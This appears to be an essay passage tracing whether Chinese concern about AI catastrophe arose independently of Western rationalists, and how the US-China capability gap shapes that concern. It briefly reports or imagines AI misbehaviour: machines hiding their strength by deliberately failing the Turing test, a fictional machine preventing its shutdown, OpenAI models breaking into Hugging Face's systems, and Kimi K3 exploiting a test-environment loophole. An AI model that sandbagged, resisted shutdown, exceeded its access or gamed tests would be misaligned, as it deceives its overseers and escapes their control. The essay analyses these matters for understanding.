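Western advocates have a reason to limit their own role in spreading the worry. Some fear that if a large American foundation began to fund safety groups at Chinese universities, Beijing would see a foreign attempt to slow down a national priority and might suppress the whole subject. One participant in a discussion among effective altruists wrote that it was very important for the idea to arise in China independently, and that "paradoxically" people like the writer wanted to help the Chinese come up with it.

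Effective altruists had worried for years about spreading their ideas abroad. When someone asked in an online discussion why *Human Compatible* had no Chinese edition, one reply warned that such ideas were hard to translate and that a poor translation could do real harm. A member of Russell's centre later reported that CITIC had published one. This caution helps explain why volunteers and a commercial publisher carried the argument into China while many of its most committed believers hesitated.

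If outsiders have good reason to stay in the background, the lack of a visible Western sponsor is weak evidence that a Chinese initiative is independent. Some arm's-length methods, such as the dialogues between scientists, are easy to see, but others leave no trace of persuasion. The participant who described the dilemma suggested changing how Americans talk about AI, on the theory that China follows the American debate anyway. The participant also suggested producing better demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real models. An engineer in Beijing who repeats such a demonstration on a Chinese model has taken the idea for the test from abroad but obtained the result herself.

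## The case that the worry arose independently

Anyone who has watched a machine beat the world's best Go players can wonder who will be in charge once machines are better at everything. On this view, people start to worry wherever they see machines overtaking them, and Western rationalists were only the first to build institutions around that worry.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* by Karson Elmgren, who researches Chinese AI, contains the clearest version of this argument. Elmgren argues that AI could transform human life, and that people usually feel anxious when the world changes in ways they can't control. Elmgren expects Chinese people to feel this as much as Americans, Inuit or Brazilians do, and quotes an idiom that means roughly "people share the same heart, and hearts share the same reason". The idiom goes back to Lu Jiuyuan, a twelfth-century philosopher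 who held that sages born beside different seas would reach the same principles.

Shared common sense would explain why experts in different countries express similar worries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. But quotations can show only that people agree, and they would also agree if some had adopted the worry from others.

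Elmgren's argument also proves less than it seems to. Railways and genetically modified crops made people anxious too, but rarely about the technology seizing power. In the same passage, Elmgren writes that Chinese AI researchers have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom, and that many younger ones follow the international debate on X. The argument therefore shows at most that Chinese scientists could have thought of the danger unaided. Showing that they did would require evidence of what particular people wrote, when they wrote it and what they had read.

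### Older versions of the fear

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch printed a letter from Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had been reading Darwin. Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day keep people the way people keep horses and dogs. He recommended destroying every machine immediately.

Karel Čapek got the idea of artificial workers turning on humans from factory production. In his play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920, a company manufactures these workers and calls them robots, from the Czech word for forced labour. The robots organise, revolt and kill every human except one builder.

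Some of these stories contain details that people now associate with the rationalists. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes "Answer", a one-page story from 1954 by the American writer Fredric Brown. Engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that now there is, and when a man lunges for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The story appeared 54 years before Omohundro's paper on why a capable machine would resist being turned off.

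In communist Poland, Stanisław Lem wrote about machines that would be dangerous without being hostile. His *Summa Technologiae* (1964) considers letting a computer manage society, and suggests that it might steer people without their noticing, even if it had no wish for power. In his later *Golem XIV*, American generals build a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan strategy, but the most intelligent one loses interest in war and lectures its makers on philosophy. Its goals change as it gets smarter, which conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

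Some of these writers drew on others. In his 1951 lecture Turing referred to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler expanded on his letter, and Lem learned about cybernetics from Wiener's book. Counting each of them as a separate discovery would repeat Tylor's mistake. Butler and Čapek do seem to have reached the worry separately, because Butler reasoned from evolution and Čapek from industrial labour, and neither had seen a computer.

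### Huang Tiejun's "super brain"

On 7 January 2015 the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* published Huang Tiejun's article "Can Humans Build a 'Super Brain'?" Huang works on visual information processing and brain-inspired intelligence, according to Peking University's *Tiejun Huang*, and the article grew out of that work. As Elmgren summarises it, Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to copying the human brain in hardware or in simulation. Because technology was progressing exponentially, he thought the world would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people. A machine brain could have parts faster and smaller than neurons, run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself repeatedly.

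Huang looked forward to it. He hoped that a super brain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and that people would merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution. He conceded that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

The date rules out Tim Urban's essay and the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* as sources, because both came later. But the English edition was already out, and celebrities had issued many warnings in 2014. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes Hawking telling the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". On 25 June 2014, China's *Science and Technology Daily* had reported Hawking's earlier remark on an American comedy programme that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. The newspaper said the prophecy recalled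 films in which robots rule the world.

At least one rationalist text may also have existed in Chinese by then. MIRI's website has a Chinese translation of the chapter on AI that Yudkowsky wrote for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. The translation uses a name the institute dropped in 2013, so the text is probably older than Huang's article, although a later translator could have copied the heading.

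The details in Huang's article point to Kurzweil's influence more than Bostrom's. Both Huang and Kurzweil argue from exponential trends and hope that humans will merge with machines. From 2015 to 2024, Huang's forecasts for human-level AI stayed close to 2045, which is Kurzweil's date for the singularity and appears on the cover of the Chinese edition of his book. The match could be chance, since 2045 is a round thirty years after 2015, but it is suggestive when combined with the other similarities.

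Huang ended with Turing's line, which he translated into classical Chinese, that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs to be done. Zhu Jiaming (2024) opens *科學的科學* ("The Science of Sciences"), an essay on AI and neighbouring disciplines, with the same line. It comes from the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). Earlier in that paper, Turing teases people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful, so anyone who had read the whole paper had come across that fear.

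Huang's case is weaker evidence that the worry arose independently than its early date suggests, because he wasn't very worried in 2015. He expected machines to surpass people, probably in part because of Turing and Kurzweil, and he welcomed the prospect. He didn't put his name to a detailed case for alarm until 2021, in the paper that took its vocabulary from Bostrom. By then the academy he led was also building large language models, so Bostrom's book may not have been the only reason he changed his mind.

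Some of his later thinking does look like his own. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser, and puts the flood of poor text from language models in the slow group. The Chinese word for "contradiction" is literally "spear-shield", and when an interviewer asked whether safety and progress were in conflict, he answered that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

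### Should anyone build strong AI?

In 2018 Huang argued about this with Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University. Zhou wrote in the January issue of the Chinese computing society's magazine that mainstream research was not heading for "strong AI", meaning a machine with a mind of its own, and that nobody knew how to build one. He thought serious researchers should not pursue it even if a way appeared, because such a machine would have no reason to keep serving people. Huang disagreed in the February issue. He had already proposed that engineers could reach general intelligence by imitating the brain, without first working out the principles of intelligence. Zeng and Sun later asked people in China the same two questions in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023).

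Zhou is stronger evidence of independent worry, because he wanted scientists to give up the goal of strong AI, and he wrote in 2018, three years before Liu and colleagues brought Bostrom's scheme into a Chinese engineering journal. His reasoning is also closer to Čapek's than to Bostrom's. He feared that a servant who acquires a mind would stop serving, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous even without consciousness or resentment. But Zhou's argument still has Western influences. The American philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI" in 1980, and Zhou could hardly have missed Hawking's and Musk's warnings about AI.

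### The historian and the tiger

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was alarmed much earlier. On 17 April 2015 the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* ran an article by Liu Liyuan (2015), *人工智能是人类的"终结者"吗？* ("Is AI Humanity's 'Terminator'?"), in which Jiang called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humans were doing. Some people had told him that a created thing could never surpass its creator. He replied that no theorem proves this, and that children are often cleverer than their parents.

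Jiang played against a computer program that learned from experts' games on the internet, and he won less than 20% of the time. Then he found a Ming dynasty line of play that wasn't in the online databases, and his winning rate rose to 70%. He reasoned that a programmer could fix the weakness by adding a rule that made the program learn from any opponent who kept beating it. He would be frightened if a program came up with such a rule by itself. People might not notice when this happened, he said, and by the time the signs were obvious it could be too late.

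He also imagined that machines planning a revolt would avoid alarming people by agreeing never to pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for human in conversation. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and Jiang presented it as his own thought. But the British novelist Ian McDonald had made the same point in *River of Gods* (2004), and Jiang was a devoted reader of science fiction who had just co-translated an anthology of stories from the journal *Nature*.

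One sentence of Jiang's has a more specific origin. He said that getting from weak to strong AI might take decades, but that some people predicted only two years from strong to super AI, and that even the longest prediction was thirty. Those two numbers come from a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked experts how likely superintelligence was within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty. Bostrom and Müller had chosen both periods for their questions, and nobody had offered thirty years as a maximum. Urban's essay quoted both figures and sorted AI into the same three grades, and its Chinese version had been circulating on WeChat for two months when Jiang spoke.

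Like a scribal error that shows which manuscript was copied, the mistake makes it very likely that part of Jiang's picture came from Bostrom's survey, perhaps through Urban or someone who had read him. Jiang may not have known this. The reporter also quotes James Barrat, whom she describes as an AI expert, on robots that learn enough to stop depending on humans. Barrat is an American documentary maker whose book *Our Final Invention* (2013) relies heavily on Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

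Two years later, on 8 July 2017, Jiang took part in a public debate in Shanghai with the computer scientist Wei Hui, the neuroscientist Lin Longnian and the sociologist Yu Hai. *Wenhui Bao* printed it as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理"刹车"* (2017), roughly "AI: Sprinting for Originality While Braking for Ethics". Jiang sounded far less like the rationalists here, arguing that catastrophe would begin with job losses. If AI could do over 90% of the work, as its promoters claimed, it could also do the new jobs they promised. Mass unemployment, he said, would then make society irreversibly unstable, and in the end AI would destroy humanity.

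Jiang compared AI developers to people who raise a tiger and tell themselves that it is still small and won't eat anyone for a long time. He asked why they didn't think about the danger before deciding whether to keep one. The image comes from an idiom about two thousand years old, found in Sima Qian's history of early China. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a similar fable, about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg before they know how to tame an owl. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton began comparing AI to a cute tiger cub, and he probably did not take the comparison from Jiang, whose version appeared in a Shanghai newspaper. The shared tiger image is good evidence that people can arrive independently at even a vivid version of the worry.

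The scientists on the stage took the danger less seriously than Jiang, though they thought it possible. When Yu said that human extinction would violate the highest principle, existence itself, Lin answered that it wasn't certain, and gave a 50% chance that machines would wipe out people and a 50% chance that people would wipe out the machines. He still wanted the work to continue, because American and British scientists would press on, and China would fall behind and suffer if it stopped. Jiang largely conceded this. He compared military AI to the atomic bomb, which Einstein had urged on Roosevelt and later regretted, and classed AI among the disputed technologies that a country now has no choice but to develop.

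Jiang accepted the label of technological pessimist and thought some technologies should be stopped at the source. The rationalists grew out of a movement of technology enthusiasts, but they made an exception for AI. Both attitudes can lead to the same warning, but they have different histories.

Other Chinese historians of science share Jiang's attitude. Liu Yidong (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Technological Risks and the Crisis of Human Security") that frontier technology is becoming harder to control and that humanity's defences all have serious holes. His keywords include "ruin-causing knowledge". Wang Yanyu (2020) lists the same term in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), which treats strong AI as a major future danger and proposes a new discipline of "machine risk studies". The term isn't a translation of anything in Bostrom. However,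 the two historians worked at the same institute, on the same funded project, and published in the same journal issue, so they count as roughly one independent source. In 2024 Liu Yidong blamed the sudden rise of AI, and the feeble response to it, on flaws in the Western model of technological development, while presenting the worry about it as Chinese.

### Zhang Bo and the rudimentary machine

Zhang Bo came to worry about losing control of machines because they had too little intelligence. He helped found Tsinghua University's AI group in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as clever as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

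He meant that engineers cannot predict or explain what a neural network will do. The network learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, which no one can read as a set of reasons. It may recognise a photograph correctly, then fail after changes to a few pixels that a person wouldn't notice. Engineers call the ability to withstand such changes robustness. Elmgren explains that Zhang divides AI into generations. Early systems followed hand-written rules and were rigid, while present ones learn from data and are neither robust nor explainable. A third generation should combine hand-written rules with learning from data.

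Zhang doubts that better engineering can remove the problem completely. He says a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so people cannot make it obey in everything. The rationalists describe a similar difficulty, but they start from imagined superhuman machines, while Zhang started from real ones that misread pictures.

The strongest evidence that Zhang's worry arose independently is its timing. He was calling these problems an immediate worry before ChatGPT appeared, and his concern came from the failures of actual systems and owed little to famous books. Western researchers had discovered many of those failures, including the small pixel changes that make a system misread an image, which a group largely at Google described in 2013. But these were ordinary computer science findings that Zhang could check in his own laboratory. He is also chief scientist of RealAI,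 a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risk.

His evidence is weaker because he was talking about something milder than catastrophe: a system can be out of control without turning against people. In 2022 Zhang's examples of harm were biased algorithms and fraud with fake videos, and he dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons. He also spoke as if his listeners already knew the story of superhuman robots breaking free. He has since told that story himself, warning of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness" and saying that people will lose control of machines that surpass them, but these later warnings are too general to trace to a source.

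A borrowed idea can easily pass for a local one, as with the "AI-45° Law" proposed by Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Elmgren points out that Zhou introduced the law soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published an influential post with a similar graph.

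### Kurzweil, Asimov and Hollywood

The main objection to the view that the worry arose independently is that all these people had absorbed Western ideas about machines. Kurzweil, Isaac Asimov and American films come up often in the Chinese discussion. Jiang used the film *Lucy*, in which a woman gains the full use of her brain, to explain the leap from strong to super AI. He used *Eagle Eye* and the television series *Person of Interest* to explain the danger of a networked machine. He took from Asimov the point that a robot's body limits the size of its brain, and added that the internet has removed this limit. Wei Hui proposed at the 2017 debate that research should stop short of human consciousness, citing the plots of *I, Robot* and Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* in support. Wenhui Bao (2017) reports that an engineer in the audience asked about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who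 had predicted in Beijing two days earlier that inorganic beings would replace organic ones.

Officials heard the worry in Western terms too. In 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured China's senior legislators on AI. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) said opinion was split between an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", and that the devil camp thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could cause a third world war. Tan named no one, but Musk had tweeted both claims. Tan's example of a warning was a report on malicious uses of AI whose lead author worked at Bostrom's institute.

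Even the wording can be traced to Hawking. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an expert's reply to him, quotes him as saying that AI "would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate". Liu Liyuan gives Chinese readers the whole thought, including the slow biological evolution that holds humans back. But in her version, "take off on its own" becomes *tuoli kongzhi*, "break free of control", which makes the loss of control clearer than it is in the English.

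Western ideas of this kind were reaching China decades before LessWrong existed. In a Mao-era article in the journal of Sun Yat-sen University, the philosopher Xiong Maosheng attacked the "reactionary" theory that machines can think and the idea that they devalue the human brain. He blamed Western bourgeois thinkers, and the editors added that Soviet revisionists had become leading promoters of the idea. The devaluation of the brain is Wiener's phrase, from *Cybernetics* (1948). Much later, the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis ran an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he had predicted that a dispute over whether to build godlike machines would end in a war that killed billions.

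None of these sources is a rationalist in the narrow sense, but not all of them are independent of the movement. Wang, the doctoral student who dismissed the singularity in 2015, traced the idea to the American novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both took up the idea, and Kurzweil later served as a director of Yudkowsky's institute. A Chinese scientist who learned the worry from Kurzweil would have learned it from someone who knew the rationalists well, though he was far more optimistic than they were.

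The objection refutes the claim that the Chinese worry is independent of the West, but it is weaker against the claim that people can reach the worry for themselves. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both read Thomas Malthus on population, but Malthus hadn't discovered natural selection, and each of them worked it out without the other. Similarly, Jiang could have got the fear of machines from *The Terminator*, but the film contains nothing about programs that write their own rules after losing at a board game. When people in different places keep reaching a similar idea from the same sources, the idea is probably easy to reach.

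An idea that people arrive at easily is also weaker evidence of danger. Butler feared the machines of 1863, which were steam engines and watches. If thoughtful people tend to imagine their creations turning on them whether or not the creations are dangerous, then even independent warnings have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose such a person gives a warning 60% of the time when the danger is real and 50% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is 1.2, so one warning raises a 10% estimate that the danger is real to only about 12%. Zhang's warning should count for more than that on the narrower question of whether engineers can control neural networks, because he would have had much less to report if the networks had worked as intended.

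People reinvented some parts of the rationalists' argument more than others. The idea that machines might surpass their makers and then take over is at least as old as Butler. Zhou, Jiang and Zhang each gave their own reasons for it. A machine hiding its strength is almost as easy to imagine, since people hide theirs. Accelerating self-improvement is harder to credit to the Chinese writers. Huang listed it in 2015, but Good had published the idea fifty years earlier, and Hawking had just repeated it on the BBC.

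The claim that a machine needs no consciousness, malice or desire for freedom to destroy humanity shows the least sign of having arisen independently in China. Zhou's rebellious servant has a mind of its own. Zhang expects catastrophe from "subjective consciousness", and Wei would stop research just before machines gained it. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang also places the danger at the point where machines become self-aware. Yu reassured the engineer who had asked about Harari that inorganic beings could not end the human species unless they were conscious, and he doubted that they ever would be.

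## Whether worry comes with leading in AI research

How engineers react to a warning about AI could depend more on what they build than on where the warning came from. On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai that American companies might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not, because the American companies had so much more computing power. Chinese companies might need to speed up until they could feel it too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. Xu hedged each of these claims with "maybe", but Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, points out that the New York Post reported him as saying Chinese companies must speed up.

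According to the research-lead hypothesis, the people who build the strongest AI systems see the danger first, while those behind them think about catching up. If so, a Chinese engineer who isn't worried may know Bostrom's argument well but work at a lab with no system advanced enough to make it feel urgent.

In a similar remark to The New York Times, carried by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua University, said people in China still see AI as being at a very early stage and think mostly about capabilities and innovation. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, found that some engineers at China's top laboratories see the apocalypse as a rich country's problem, and say they trail the Americans by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Journal that people at American laboratories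 may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. But she also said Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating effects on society, which would still be true if China took the lead.

Xu had a commercial interest in his conclusion. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, and faster AI development brings it more customers. However, he said the same day that the company couldn't make enough to meet demand.

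### Short of chips, far from takeoff

Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in *China is scared of AI* that China and the United States differ mainly over recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. American technology leaders think it may soon run faster than people can control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they are short of computing power and believe rapid self-improvement is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and people who don't expect a crisis soon have little reason to slow down.

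Computing power matters so much because the loop needs it both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments they design. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips could hand all its programming to AI and still complete only about a tenth as many experiments. At China's main AI conference in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still trained their strongest models largely on foreign chips, which they reached through partners abroad (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

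Chan calls Chinese models nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and thinks they probably pose many of the same risks. His argument depends on a difference in how soon developers expect the next jump in capability, not on Chinese models being weak.

Some Chinese developers seem to expect it sooner than Chan suggests. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing company Z.ai, told employees the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, says Chinese firms take general intelligence and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier.

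The chip shortage may even have affected what Chinese researchers think intelligence is. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian (2026) finds that many of them expect human-level AI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from what happens when it acts. A robot can't act and learn as fast as a program can rewrite code, so improvement would be gradual. This theory suits a country with many robot factories and few advanced chips, whereas the American theory of AI that rewrites its own code suits one with many chips and few robot factories.

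Qian thinks necessity, government policy and real conviction developed together. In at least one case, the conviction certainly came before the chip shortage. Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua scientist who warned about uncontrollable neural networks, pioneered the study of embodied AI in China in the 1980s, long before the United States restricted chip exports.

Chinese laboratories also automate AI research without calling it self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company known for its commercial focus, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Developers like these could approach a takeoff while still describing it as remote.

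### The size of the gap

Xu's and Chan's arguments lead to different predictions. If people worry because of what their own models do, Chinese worry should grow as Chinese models improve, even if American ones improve faster. If they worry because they expect a takeoff, it should grow when they get more chips. Rivalry may also give people a motive to dismiss the danger. Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that many Chinese critics say a slowdown would protect the American lead. That motive should weaken as the lead shrinks.

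In late 2026 the gap was between two and nine months. The low figure comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks "open-weight" models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. For each one, he looked up when a closed model had first reached the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports his finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

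The high figure is partly a forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the gap might reach nine months because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia. American companies had also strengthened their defences against distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. On one widely used index, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 and Moonshot's scored 47. The research group Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind an Anthropic model that was no longer the company's best.

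Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to.

Percentage gaps in test scores are less informative, because when strong models bunch near the top of a test, a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in ability. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* compares a DeepSeek score of 81.1 with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes a Stanford report that called the gap "effectively closed" when it was 2.7% in March.

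The measurements also disagree on the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an American government agency found DeepSeek's best model eight months behind in spring 2026 and the gap widening, while an independent index showed the gap holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that by July Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* found that the lag of open models had increased slightly from an earlier average of three months. Any claim that Chinese worry rises as the gap narrows therefore depends on which measure is used.

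A lag of a few months can make a real difference to what engineers see. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that closed models could complete, half the time, tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. Open models would reach that level about 4.4 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also found that the length of task closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months is a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, so a Chinese team would see its model complete tasks of roughly five to seven hours.

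But the gap looks too short to explain the whole difference in attitude. Even on the highest estimate, nine months, Chinese models at the end of November 2026 are about as capable as the public American models of late February. Dario Amodei published his warning in January, so Chinese developers now have models about as capable as those Anthropic was selling when he wrote it. Xu could reply that American companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves and that those are the ones that frighten their staff, a claim that outside comparisons can't settle.

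### After DeepSeek

The closest thing to a natural experiment is DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first comparable model, and DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around then. If being close to the lead brings worry, Chinese worry should have risen in the following months.

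Chinese readers took more interest in Western essays about AI catastrophe after R1 was released. Three of the four essays whose coverage Duff counted appeared after the release, including the two that drew the most articles. But Americans were also writing more of them, so the increase may reflect the larger number of essays as much as a change in Chinese readers' attitudes.

Chinese policy turned further towards growth. In April 2025 Xi Jinping used a Politburo study session on AI to call for a nationwide effort to achieve "self-reliance", according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 focused on "AI+", which means putting AI into manufacturing and the rest of the economy, Chatham House reported. The plan also directed researchers to explore routes to AGI. By June 2026 DeepSeek hoped to at least double the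 size of every department to pursue AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*.

This surprised some Western rationalists, who had expected China's government to avoid AGI because it values control so highly. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, collects their failed forecasts, including that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete. One person it criticised replied that DeepSeek's success had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI.

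Chinese officials also grew more concerned, but the timing doesn't support the hypothesis. China launched its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, weeks after R1, so officials must have planned it before R1 came out. The signs of concern that Chan lists for 2026 mostly followed events involving American models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and in July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

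China's response to Mythos shows that fear of a rival's dangerous AI system can lead a government to speed up development of its own. The model alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had done so.

This may still change. On 23 November 2026, the New York Times ran an opinion article predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. The state-run Global Times replied in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* that the prediction read like fiction.

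### What Chinese developers do about extreme risks

Safety work takes money and time, so it is a better sign of worry than what people say in interviews. At the July 2026 conference, Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of obeying government rules. The laboratories mostly did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Several people argued that a shortage of chips leaves less computing power for testing. A company can therefore neglect safety because it is behind, even if its engineers are worried.

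Published safety frameworks set out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if a model comes close to them. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The most detailed Chinese framework came from outside the companies, when Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one in July 2025 with "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory tested models for dangers including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, and found that none had crossed a red line. Concordia had spent years bringing Western alignment research to China, so the framework owes as much to Western ideas as to Chinese progress.

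In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but about level with Meta and xAI, two American companies that were also behind the leaders in research. This fits well with the hypothesis that worry comes with leading in research. However, the top three companies also have the closest ties to the rationalists, and the institute that wrote the test comes from the same circles.

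Moonshot took the most concrete step. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users who have a model's weights can often remove its refusals, so leaving out dangerous knowledge is one of the few protections likely to last after release. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain, and the released model was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

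This somewhat supports the hypothesis, because Moonshot was making the strongest open-weight model in the world at the time. But the company was guarding against criminals, which a developer can do without believing that a machine might act on its own.

Chinese developers have begun to run into that problem too. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", and an American security firm found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to Mint's *AI race*. Tang Jie has promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI systems reach decisions. He announced it alongside the self-improvement project, as Chan's argument implies someone who expects a takeoff would. What Z.ai spends on this work will be better evidence than the promise.

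### Worried governments and leading governments

Governments' alarm about AI has not matched their countries' standing in AI research. Stanford counted 50 major AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Its earlier count for 2024 found only three from all of Europe. Yet Britain convened the first global summit on AI safety, and Canada has also voiced more alarm than one would expect from a country with so few frontier models. Britain is closer to frontier research than its number of models would indicate, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Canada has nothing comparable.

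The US government, by contrast, gave AI safety less priority while American companies led the field. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

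Being ahead in AI can itself give a country reasons to hurry. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. A government that is warned mainly about losing its lead may pay little attention to the dangers of AI itself.

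A defender could reasonably limit the hypothesis to the people who build AI, since officials in Washington don't watch models misbehave in a laboratory. But then it can't explain why officials in Beijing are calm either, which Chan's argument is partly meant to do.

### Rationalists at the leading laboratories

More fundamentally, comparing American and Chinese developers can't easily separate the effect of leading in research from the effect of rationalist ideas. Those ideas influenced the founders and early staff of all three leading Western laboratories, in the United States and Britain.

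DeepMind began in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute for his doctoral work on superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he named AI as his number one risk for the century. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the institute's annual conference. Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor, also invested.

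In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", in an essay that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's announcement disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first round of investment.

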